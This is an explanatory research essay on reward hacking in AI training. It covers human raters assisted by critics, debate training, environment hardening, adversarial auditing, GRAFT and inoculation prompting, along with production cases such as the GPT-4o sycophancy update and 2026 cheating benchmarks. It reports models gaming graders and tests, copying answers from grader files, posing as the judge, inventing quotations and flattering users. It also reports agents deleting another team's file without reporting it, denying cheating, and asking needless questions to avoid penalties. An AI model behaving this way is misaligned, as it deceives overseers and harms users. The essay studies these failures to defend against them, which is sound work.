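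On the story task, the oracle rewarded only the choice of answer, not the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and raters more often marked themselves unsure. On programs, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

### What the reward model could not see

The reward model for the story task was trained on judgments people made without a time limit. Training with it raised the false positive rate by 24.1 points, about as much as training with the general reward model (23.5 points). That looks like evidence that giving raters more time does not help.

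It is weak evidence, because the reward model was given the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the stories. It could learn what a persuasive argument looks like but could not check one. Most of what the raters gained from their extra time therefore never reached the policy. The same could happen to ratings made with a critic's help, if the reward model trained on them is not given the critic's points and cannot infer them.

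Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, also found that the study's code cut each story to roughly its first tenth before showing it to the policy. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. When they reran the training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

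With two options and no usable story, honest attempts earned little more reward than guesses, however long training lasted, so the policy could gain mainly by making its arguments sound better. Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer base model and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer setup but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text.

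Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters often can't check long documents either. That is true of many rating jobs, but it doesn't explain why the policy should also lack the story. The rerun covered only the general reward model and included no human raters, so people might still have approved more of the remaining wrong answers.

This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the software cut short only about a third of the problem descriptions and the reward came from running tests. That result remains the better evidence that preference training can make wrong answers harder for people to catch.

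### Critics that catch more bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested whether a critic could help people catch such answers. They trained it mostly on code with bugs that contractors had inserted. The contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each new bug at least once in three tries, so the training data focused on bugs that critics had trouble finding. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

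Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors and more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The model also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than people did. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, but they wrote fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the software library involved, which more time might not have fixed.

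The team also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. But they show that real training data contained errors that raters had approved and a critic could find.

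The critic also invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its draft wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but no more complete than the critic's own. They included fewer invented bugs than the critic did. Most of their edits kept or deleted its comments, and they added new ones less often. Teams of people and critics seem better at filtering out false alarms, which lower *h*, than at finding exploits the critic has missed.

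### Why a fixed set of errors is a poor test

These results concern existing answers. A policy trained on the assisted ratings would produce different answers, and a critic that does very well on the existing ones can leave the policy's incentive to exploit raters unchanged or strengthen it.

Suppose honest attempts at hard problems succeed one time in five, and raters approve every correct answer. They also approve 30% of ordinary mistakes, so *h* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. In a less common kind of wrong answer, the mistake is well hidden, and raters approve 70% of these. The raters then get a critic that never raises a false alarm. It cuts their approval of ordinary mistakes to 5% but misses the well-hidden ones. If nine in ten wrong answers in a test set are ordinary mistakes, the raters' false positive rate falls from 34% to 11.5%.

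In training, however, *h* has also fallen, to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The well-hidden mistake still scores 0.7, so its advantage over honest attempts has grown from 0.26 to 0.46 and it spreads faster. If it eventually makes up nearly all the policy's answers, the raters' false positive rate will be about 70%, with or without the critic.

The critic also gives the policy a clearer signal about how to solve the problems, because a correct attempt now earns 0.95 more than an ordinary mistake, up from 0.7. If the policy learns quickly, *h* may pass 0.7 before the exploit takes over. A fixed test set can't show whether *h* will pass 0.7 in time, but it can show whether the critic lowers acceptance of the best-hidden mistakes, though only if the set contains enough of them and someone reports them separately.

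### When help passes on the helper's mistakes

People may also trust a critic too much. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls AI critiques a natural way to improve human rating, but warns that raters may struggle to tell whether a critique is accurate.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured this with people who fact-checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the team compared nine kinds of AI help on those.

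Showing raters the search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy. Raters with this help got 73.3% right, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. Their accuracy was higher where the AI's verdict was correct (79.3% against 71.3%) and not measurably lower where it was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict got up to 86% right where the AI was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong.

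The team's best arrangement let the AI decide where it was confident and gave the remaining sentences, with evidence, to people, whose majority vote decided. It reached 91.3% accuracy. If this arrangement supplied training rewards, no person would see an answer that the AI confidently approved, so an exploit that reliably fooled the AI would never reach a human rater.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger study of 416 people and 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. One kind of help offered three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. The other split the question into parts and had Gemini fill in the answers it was confident about. The team took the most common answer among three raters.

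Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidates and 64.5% with the divided questions. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet had got wrong when tested alone, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those that Gemini had got wrong. Gains on the questions that the models got right roughly offset these losses.

The unsafe plans come closest to exploits, since approving one is a false positive. Unaided raters misjudged about 10% of the detailed unsafe plans. Raters with help misjudged about 19% or 15%, depending on the kind of help. A policy trained on the assisted verdicts would have earned more reward for such plans than one trained on the unaided verdicts.

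Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the differences. Their assistants suggested answers, whereas a critic looks for faults in someone else's answer. But a critic that reports no fault still gives a kind of verdict, and a rater who trusts it may look less carefully.

### Practice and time

Jain and colleagues repeated their study after the same pool of raters had gained practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of the rise may reflect which raters stayed. Showing evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters significantly less accurate. Help that lowers *f* for beginners can therefore raise it for experienced raters, so a developer would need to measure *f* again as the raters improve.

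Practice might help raters less in preference training than in these studies, where the kind of answer stayed the same. A policy's mistakes change as it learns, so experience with one round's exploits may not help raters spot the next round's.

The evidence on time is weaker. Shi and colleagues found that raters who took much longer were not consistently more accurate, and the contractors who spent fifty minutes on a critique still missed bugs that a model caught. Neither team gave otherwise identical groups different time limits. Slow raters may have had harder questions, so extra time could still help even though these comparisons don't show it.

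### Shared blind spots

A critic is most useful when it catches errors the rater would have missed. Shi and colleagues measured how much errors overlap, using a correlation that is 0 when two sources make errors independently and 1 when they make errors on exactly the same questions. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

If two checkers each miss 30% of exploits and their errors are independent, both will miss 9% of exploits. If their errors have a correlation of 0.41, both will miss about 18%, and at 0.60 about 22%. At 0.60, adding the second checker removes little more than a quarter of the first one's misses. Training makes this worse, because the exploits that both checkers miss are the ones that keep earning reward.

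Sonnet and Gemini come from different companies, whereas McAleese and colleagues started their critic from the same saved model as the ChatGPT versions they used, which may make the overlap larger. If that model learned the wrong behavior for a library function, the policy can write a bug as a result and the critic can miss it for the same reason. A critic from another developer, or a person who knows the library, is more likely to notice the bug.

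There is also an argument for using a close relative of the policy, because it is about as capable and may detect the policy's tricks better than a weaker, unrelated model would. One experiment gives direct evidence on how these two effects balance.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used reinforcement learning from AI feedback to train a Gemini model to solve competition-style maths problems, with and without a critic. A weaker Gemini model, which did not change during training, judged the solutions. In the version with a critic, the judge also read a short critique arguing that the solution was wrong. The same network wrote both the solutions and the critiques. A solution earned the share of the judge's eight votes that it won, and the critique earned the rest.

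Without the critic, the reward rose while accuracy fell. The policy learned to add passages posing as the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy did not learn to add such passages. Accuracy held steady after peaking at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with an oracle reward. A critic can therefore limit exploitation even when it shares every parameter with the policy.

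This critic kept learning as the policy changed. Preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than runs with no critic. That is discouraging for the usual way of helping human raters, in which developers finish training the critic before the ratings begin.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. The weakened judge was more accurate when the policy could reply to the critique.

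Slower training may account for part of the main result. To keep training stable with two roles, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solutions. The policy with a critic had therefore had less training at any given step, which would postpone an exploit even if the critic did nothing. Slower training less obviously explains the higher peak. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploitation of the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that experiment were too easy for its policy.

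### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained one copy of a policy on people's unaided ratings and another on their assisted ratings, then measured how much each exploits its raters. McAleese and colleagues called a comparison of the final policies the ideal test of a critic, but did not run it because of the expense. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, though they acknowledged some doubt because a critic can introduce consistent biases of its own.

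Programming would suit such an experiment because a test suite hidden from the raters can measure correctness. Copies of one policy would train on the same problems, with the same number of steps and learning rate, and differ only in their raters. One group of raters would work unaided for ten minutes per program and another for fifty. A third would have a fixed critic, and a fourth would have a critic retrained after each round. Another copy would train on the oracle reward for comparison. The problems would need to include some that the policy usually solves and some that it rarely solves, because the threshold implies that exploitation will be greatest on the hard ones.

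The reward model in each group would need the same information as the raters, including any critique. After each round, the researchers would sort the wrong programs by kind and measure how often the policy produced each kind and how often raters approved it. They would also need the approval rate of honest attempts, which studies of critics rarely report.

The results would separate three effects that a fixed test set mixes together. If a critic only delays an exploit, the exploit should spread much as it does with unaided raters, but later. If the critic deters it, the exploit should become rarer as training continues. If training produces a replacement exploit, raters should keep rejecting the first round's mistakes while their overall false positive rate climbs again. Each version would need several runs, since chance affects which exploit a policy learns first.

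A fairly small policy might be enough to start with, because in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, undeserved credit from the weaker judge grew by about the same amount in policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Paying the raters would be the main expense. Wen and colleagues trained their reward model for the story task on 8,525 examples. The same number of ratings would take about 1,420 hours at ten minutes each and 7,100 hours at fifty. Three rounds with all four groups of raters would take roughly 34,000 hours. At the $15 an hour that Shi and colleagues paid, that is about $510,000 for a single run of each version, and programmers would cost more. Leaving out the fifty-minute group would reduce the total to about $190,000. Few academic groups could pay for enough repeats, but a company that trains leading models could.

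## Attempts to remove exploits or stop training from learning them

Besides hiring better raters, a developer who finds an exploit can add a *patch*, a rule that rejects that one trick. This is the quickest remedy, but exact checking can remove a whole class of exploits. A developer can also let the policy learn the exploit but keep what it learned out of the finished model.

### Patches and the nearest unblocked strategy

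Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that when programmers patch an AI to block a harmful strategy, it tends to switch to a similar one that the patch doesn't cover. Suppose an AI has the goal of making people happy, and its programmers forbid it to give anyone heroin. If heroin was the best way to reach the goal, the next best is probably another drug with nearly the same effect that the rule doesn't mention. Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy" and expects it to recur with each new patch.

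The argument applies only when the system is searching for anything that meets its goal, there are too many possibilities to list, and the programmers cannot define exactly what they want. In noughts and crosses, a program barred from the centre square has no near-equivalent to use instead, and anyone can confirm this by checking all nine squares. A chess program does not need repeated patches against false wins, because the rules define checkmate.

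When a policy is trained by gradient updates, a replacement exploit must meet two more conditions. Raters must approve it often enough for it to earn more than the average answer, and the policy must already produce it sometimes. The "nearest" exploit is therefore roughly the one with the most exposure, as in the runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked a leading trick, and it doesn't have to resemble the old one.

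Resemblance between exploits can still matter, because learning one may make similar ones more common. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, where it learned to cheat by replacing the test. When they then gave it programming problems with visible tests, it wrote the expected answers straight into its code about 31% of the time, compared with 8.8% before training, although the puzzles had offered no chance to practise this. The behaviour mostly disappeared when the prompts looked less like those used in training.

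A patch made before training only has to address the exploits that the starting policy produces, while one made halfway through may also have to address related exploits that the policy has learned during training.

Cursor, a company that trains its coding model Composer on real use, describes two ways the model learned to avoid negative rewards for failing. Training originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Counting invalid requests as failures does not prevent these unnecessary questions.

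### Hardening a whole environment

Developers can also block many exploits at once. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much this helps with AI agents, which ran commands and edited files to do jobs such as cleaning data or tracing a fault through server logs. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It found an index file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps, instead of the eight or so needed to do the task honestly.

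Thaman hardened the workspace by removing files the agents did not need, varying names and intermediate values between runs, checking each step, and protecting the grader. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%. The agents completed 82.8% of the tasks, compared with 83.2% before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After Thaman removed the index file, o3 searched the log legitimately.

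Thaman also tried each measure alone, which gives a small test of Yudkowsky's argument. Each one cut exploits by between 20% and 41.5%, so the agents did not often switch to another shortcut when one was closed. If these reductions had simply multiplied, all four measures together would have left exploits in 1.3% of runs, and the actual figure was lower.

But Thaman tested finished models and retrained none of them in the hardened workspace. The experiment measured how often the models' existing habits still led them to use exploits, which may be very different from what a policy would learn there over thousands of rewarded attempts. A comparison of two DeepSeek models with the same base model suggests that training matters. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. Their training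 differed in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap.

Thaman then made the tasks harder without adding any shortcuts. The typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and exploits became more common in all 13 models. In o3 they rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Two Claude models that had used no exploits on the standard tasks used them in 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder runs, though increases that small could be chance. The models were not trained between the two versions, so this does not directly test the threshold, but it suggests that difficult tasks may need a more hardened workspace than easy ones.

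### Searching for flaws before training

Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening, because it addresses exploits already seen and better models may find subtler ones. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, try to catch flaws before the policy exploits them by training one model to find flaws and another to recognise them.

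The method starts with a fixed reward model trained on human preferences. A language model called the Hacker learns by reinforcement learning to get high scores from it. A small classifier called the Auditor learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers, and the Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit. The two train against each other, and the Auditor also trains on older exploits it had missed.

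The Auditor estimates the probability that an answer is genuine from the reward model's internal activations, the numbers the reward model uses to compute its score, rather than from the answer's text. It uses the activations because a good answer and an exploit can get the same score for different reasons. In a test with 500 of each, all chosen for high scores, the reward model gave the good answers an average score of 0.91 and the exploits 0.89. The Auditor gave the good answers an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine and the exploits 0.21.

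Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and use it to train a new policy, whose reward is

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where *R* is the reward model's score, *A* is the Auditor's probability that the answer is genuine, and *γ* sets the severity. With *γ* at 2, an answer that the Auditor puts at 0.89 keeps 79% of its score, and one that it puts at 0.21 keeps only 4%.

The table gives results for a policy of 8 billion parameters on three kinds of exploit. Lower figures are better.

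| Training | Gives in to a user who is wrong | Average answer length (tokens) | Games the tests in programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

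The Auditor did not make the policy less useful. With the Auditor, the policy solved 38.4% of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 37.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Retraining the reward model on known exploits undid about 73% of the rise in giving in to users but only 46% of the rise in gaming tests. The Auditor undid about 93% and 73%, respectively. With the Auditor, the policy still gamed tests nearly five times as often as before training, so the Auditor made these exploits harder to use but did not remove them.

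According to Beigi and colleagues, the Auditor did better because it checks answers throughout training, whereas a policy can eventually learn to evade a one-time fix. That explanation is doubtful, because the Auditor itself is frozen while the policy trains. Its advantage may come from how sharply it cuts the reward, or from information in the activations that the score leaves out. It still misses 5% to 9% of exploits, depending on the kind. If those misses follow a pattern that a policy can reproduce, the policy could learn that pattern in a longer run.

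An Auditor also works best on the kind of exploit it was trained on. One trained on sycophantic answers kept the average answer to 178 tokens, close to the 162 tokens achieved by an Auditor trained on length. But it lowered test gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code lowered it to 19.6%.

This method has more trouble correcting human raters' own mistakes. The Auditor's examples of good answers are ones people preferred. The team checked these against a separate measure for each task. Without such a measure, a wrong answer that people reliably approve would enter the Auditor's training as a good one.

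### What a finite evaluation leaves out

Wang and Huang argue that no amount of this work can finish the job. Their proof that a policy neglects whatever its evaluation leaves out rests on four assumptions:

- The quality of an answer has more than one aspect.
- The evaluation covers only some of the aspects.
- The policy responds to the evaluation.
- The policy has a limited amount of effort to divide among the aspects.

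Each aspect has a value *w* to the developer, and each measured aspect earns a reward *r*. A number *λ* between 0 and 1 describes how far the policy's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the developer's aims, which it may have partly absorbed. The policy then acts as if each aspect had the weight

$$\tilde{w} = \begin{cases} \lambda r + (1-\lambda)w & \text{if the evaluation measures it} \\ (1-\lambda)w & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

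Suppose the developer of the cinema program cares equally about short and long queues, but raters test only short ones. Let *w* and *r* be 1 and *λ* be 0.5, so that short queues have a weight of 1 and long queues 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the policy puts 80% of its effort into short queues, and total quality is 5% lower than with an even split, which would be best. With *λ* at 0.9, the policy puts 99% of its effort into short queues, and total quality is 23% lower than with an even split.

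The proof guarantees some loss, but the loss can be small. Neglect is also milder than exploitation. For example, a correct program with confusing variable names is worse in one aspect of quality, but it still does its task.

The second assumption is the most open to challenge. Wang and Huang assume that an evaluation has a gap and show what follows. Effort on a measured aspect can also improve an unmeasured one, which they accept would reduce the loss. A rater who has time to check only two aspects of each answer, but picks them at random, still gives every aspect some reward on average. The policy learns from that average over many answers, so random checks cover more aspects than any single verdict does.

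Their argument is stronger for agents with many tools. An agent can use each tool well or badly, and the same is true of each pair of tools that work together. If every pair matters, 5 tools have 15 aspects to evaluate and 20 tools have 210. A developer who runs three checks per tool covers every aspect with 5 tools but 29% of them with 20. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

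### Where exact checking escapes the argument

The proof does not apply to an evaluation that covers every aspect of quality. Wang and Huang consider such an evaluation unrealistic for AI in general but possible in formal verification, where a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

In the cinema exercise, a computer could test a program on all 88,572 possible queues of up to ten people in seconds, but a program that first goes wrong at the eleventh customer would still pass. A proof that the program prints "YES" exactly when everyone can get change covers queues of every length. If the reward required such a proof, no program that fails on any queue would earn it, however many programs the policy tried.

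A proof rules out only the exploits that its specification covers. Proving that a program gives the right output does not guarantee that its code is readable, just as a memory-safe language rules out memory bugs but does not prevent other kinds. Anything outside the exact check can still go wrong, as the arguments did when Wen and colleagues rewarded only the correct choice of answer. A policy can also exploit a mistake in the specification. Nobody knows how to write a specification for much of what people rate, such as advice or essays.

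### The non-adversarial principle

Patches, stronger raters and auditors are meant to keep the policy's training from finding exploits, but the training is still a search that may find them. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, advises against relying on such a search to find no exploits. Its *non-adversarial principle* is that developers should not run a search for ways to hurt them.

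The entry distinguishes three ways to keep an advanced AI from misusing the internet. *Direction* means building an AI that would do good things with a connection. *Limitation* means building one that does not think about or act on the internet until its developers approve it. *Opposition* means assuming the AI would misuse a connection, and so unplugging its computer and shielding it against radio signals. Arbital recommends opposition only as a fallback, because it works only if the designers have thought of every route the AI might find.

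In preference training, making raters harder to fool is a form of opposition. Limitation would mean not training on tasks that raters judge badly. Direction would mean getting a policy that tries to do the task properly even when it could fool the rater, which is what developers hope training will produce.

In adversarial auditing, Beigi and colleagues reward a separate model, the Hacker, for finding exploits that help to protect another policy. Security teams have long attacked their own systems for the same reason. Users never need to interact with the Hacker, so rewarding it for finding exploits conflicts less with the principle than it seems to.

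A more basic difficulty is that training on imperfect rewards cannot fully follow the principle, because it reinforces wrong answers that raters approve, even if nobody meant to look for exploits. Only using a perfect reward, or no longer training on rewards, would stop this. Developers can still shorten the search for exploits or reduce the harm when training finds one.

### Deleting what the policy learned from exploits

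Ward and colleagues take this last approach with GRAFT, a method published in October 2026. It lets the policy learn exploits but tries to confine them to a part of the network that developers later delete.

The developers first freeze a trained model and add two equal sets of new neurons, called the *retain* and *forget* adapters. Both are active while the model answers prompts. An automatic monitor then checks the answers for known signs of cheating. Unflagged answers update both adapters, while flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter and use the rest of the model.

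The monitor determines only where the policy learns from an answer. It never changes the reward, because penalising the exploits that a monitor detects can favour those it misses. The double-strength update also helps avoid such a penalty. Without it, flagged answers would have less influence than others, so the monitor would act as a weak penalty.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on the arithmetic puzzles from Khalifa and colleagues, in which a policy can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files that check it. Their 8-billion-parameter policy cheated in 4.7% of answers at the start, and the monitor could recognise fewer than half of those cheats. They also trained the retain adapter separately on programming problems where cheating was impossible.

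| Training | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged answers | about 26% |
| Both adapters always updated, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, after deleting the forget adapter | 1.6% |

With no intervention, the policy cheated in most of its answers. Under GRAFT, it cheated in up to 38% of answers during training, but deleting the forget adapter removed nearly all of the cheating. The remaining policy's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting policy's. The third row shows that deleting half the new neurons was not enough by itself, so the reduction in cheating depended on directing the updates.

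The exploits that the monitor could not recognise never became common under GRAFT. The threshold partly explains this, because one rewarded exploit raises the average that any other exploit has to beat. Suppose honest attempts earn 0.6 and an exploit that always works earns 1. That exploit beats the average by 0.4 when no other exploit is common, but by only about 0.25 once another equally successful exploit makes up 38% of answers. Penalising the other exploit removes it and restores the full 0.4 advantage.

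This cannot be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked on fixed examples, where the policy's choices do not affect what it learns from. Ward and colleagues used GRAFT to train a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate records of agents at work. Half the records contained cheating, and the team labelled only a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model cheated on none. Given the same instruction, a model trained with every cheating record removed cheated on about 30% of tasks, and one with the two adapters but no directed updates cheated on about 80%. Without the instruction, models trained with most methods cheated little, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The team trained only one model with each method.

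GRAFT can fail if the policy starts cheating in every answer, because it then produces no honest solutions to learn from. In one small test, an ordinary penalty did slightly better for this reason. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and disappear when it is removed. If undetected cheats have little in common with detected ones, the retain adapter may learn them. The monitors in these tests were simple programs with known blind spots, rather than people or language models. Apart from the run on fixed examples, the largest model had 8 billion parameters, and each task took a single answer. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model as large as the leading ones.

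GRAFT also does not correct the rater's mistake. If developers kept training the finished policy with the same rewards but without routing, the exploit would still receive high rewards, and the policy could learn it again.

### Asking for the exploit during training

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) has a similar aim but needs no change to the network. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out when they test the model. For example, to stop a model from learning to cheat on tests, they ask during training for code that works only on the tests provided.

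This probably works partly because the update has less to change. In a simple softmax model trained on examples, the push towards an example answer is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's existing probability of giving that answer. If the model would cheat 1% of the time, the push from a cheating example is at 99% of full strength. If the instruction raises that probability to 90%, the push falls to 10%. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that best bring out a behaviour before training also protect best against learning it.

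They found that the method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach. In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper from about the same time, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues got a similar result with a short instruction in the system prompt (the text that sets up a model before the user's request). According to Anthropic's summary of the first team's work, more passes through the training data sometimes weakened the effect.

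Those experiments mostly used fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the instruction also changes which answers the policy generates. Khalifa and colleagues tested the instruction on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and both cheated in nearly all their answers during training. When the team removed the instruction, the cheating almost disappeared.

But a policy that cheats all the time gets little practice at solving problems. Ward and colleagues found that with inoculation, the policy still cheated sometimes on the arithmetic puzzles and learned less than it did with GRAFT. When they made cheating impossible on half the puzzles, so that the policy had to solve them, inoculation did as well as GRAFT on both counts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared inoculation with several kinds of penalty on a 4-billion-parameter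 model. The best of these methods performed about as well as training in an environment with no loophole.

Inoculation may do more to limit what else a model learns when it learns to cheat than to stop the cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied these wider effects in 2025 in coding environments used to train production models. According to Thaman's summary, a model that learned to cheat went on to show deception and sabotage in some tests, and certain countermeasures reduced these effects. Inoculation prompts were among the methods they tried. The cheating itself can continue throughout training even when its wider effects are limited.

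Inoculation prompting depends on the developer being able to describe the unwanted behaviour. Tampering with a test file is easy to describe, but a persuasive mistake that no rater has noticed is much harder. The trained policy can also still cheat, and a user's prompt that resembles the training prompt could trigger it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common countermeasures can hide bad behaviour until a particular context triggers it, and that some system prompts still make inoculated models misbehave.

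## What production models show about cheating under stricter checks

Companies train the leading models on a far larger scale than any of these experiments, and they keep changing their graders, tasks and penalties. Outsiders see little of this. They can measure how often a finished model cheats, but any given rate could have several causes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

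In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The same update included other changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

If so, the main signal had deterred flattery without removing it. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer 0.4 and a frank one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.8 and 0.5. If these scores stay the same and users' ratings make up a fifth of the reward, flattery earns 0.10 less than frankness and becomes rarer. If users' ratings make up half, flattery earns 0.05 more and becomes more common. The two answers earn equal rewards when users' ratings make up 40%.

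The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. But the user trial measured approval, so it was unlikely to reveal an exploit that worked by winning approval. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test and trial results looked good.

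Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users try new versions early, and block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability even when other results were good. These measures help catch a bad model before release, but they don't change which answers earn reward. The company also promised to adjust training to steer models away from sycophancy.

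### The figures from December 2026

The newest models appear to cheat much less than their predecessors, according to figures from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report of this decline on 6 December under the question "The end of reward hacking?" (*Reward hacking* is the usual name for exploiting a grader.)

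The tracker gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

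Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table combines results from the tracker with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
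| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its place relative to Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for the small sample to explain. Faisal notes that Gray Swan funds these tests itself, under rules meant to prevent conflicts of interest, but that AI developers also pay it for private evaluations.

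Other tests from 2026 found far more cheating, mostly in older models. In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a UK government study had cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) described a test of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% legitimately. They cheated by finding published solutions online or reading the answer from the test's own files.

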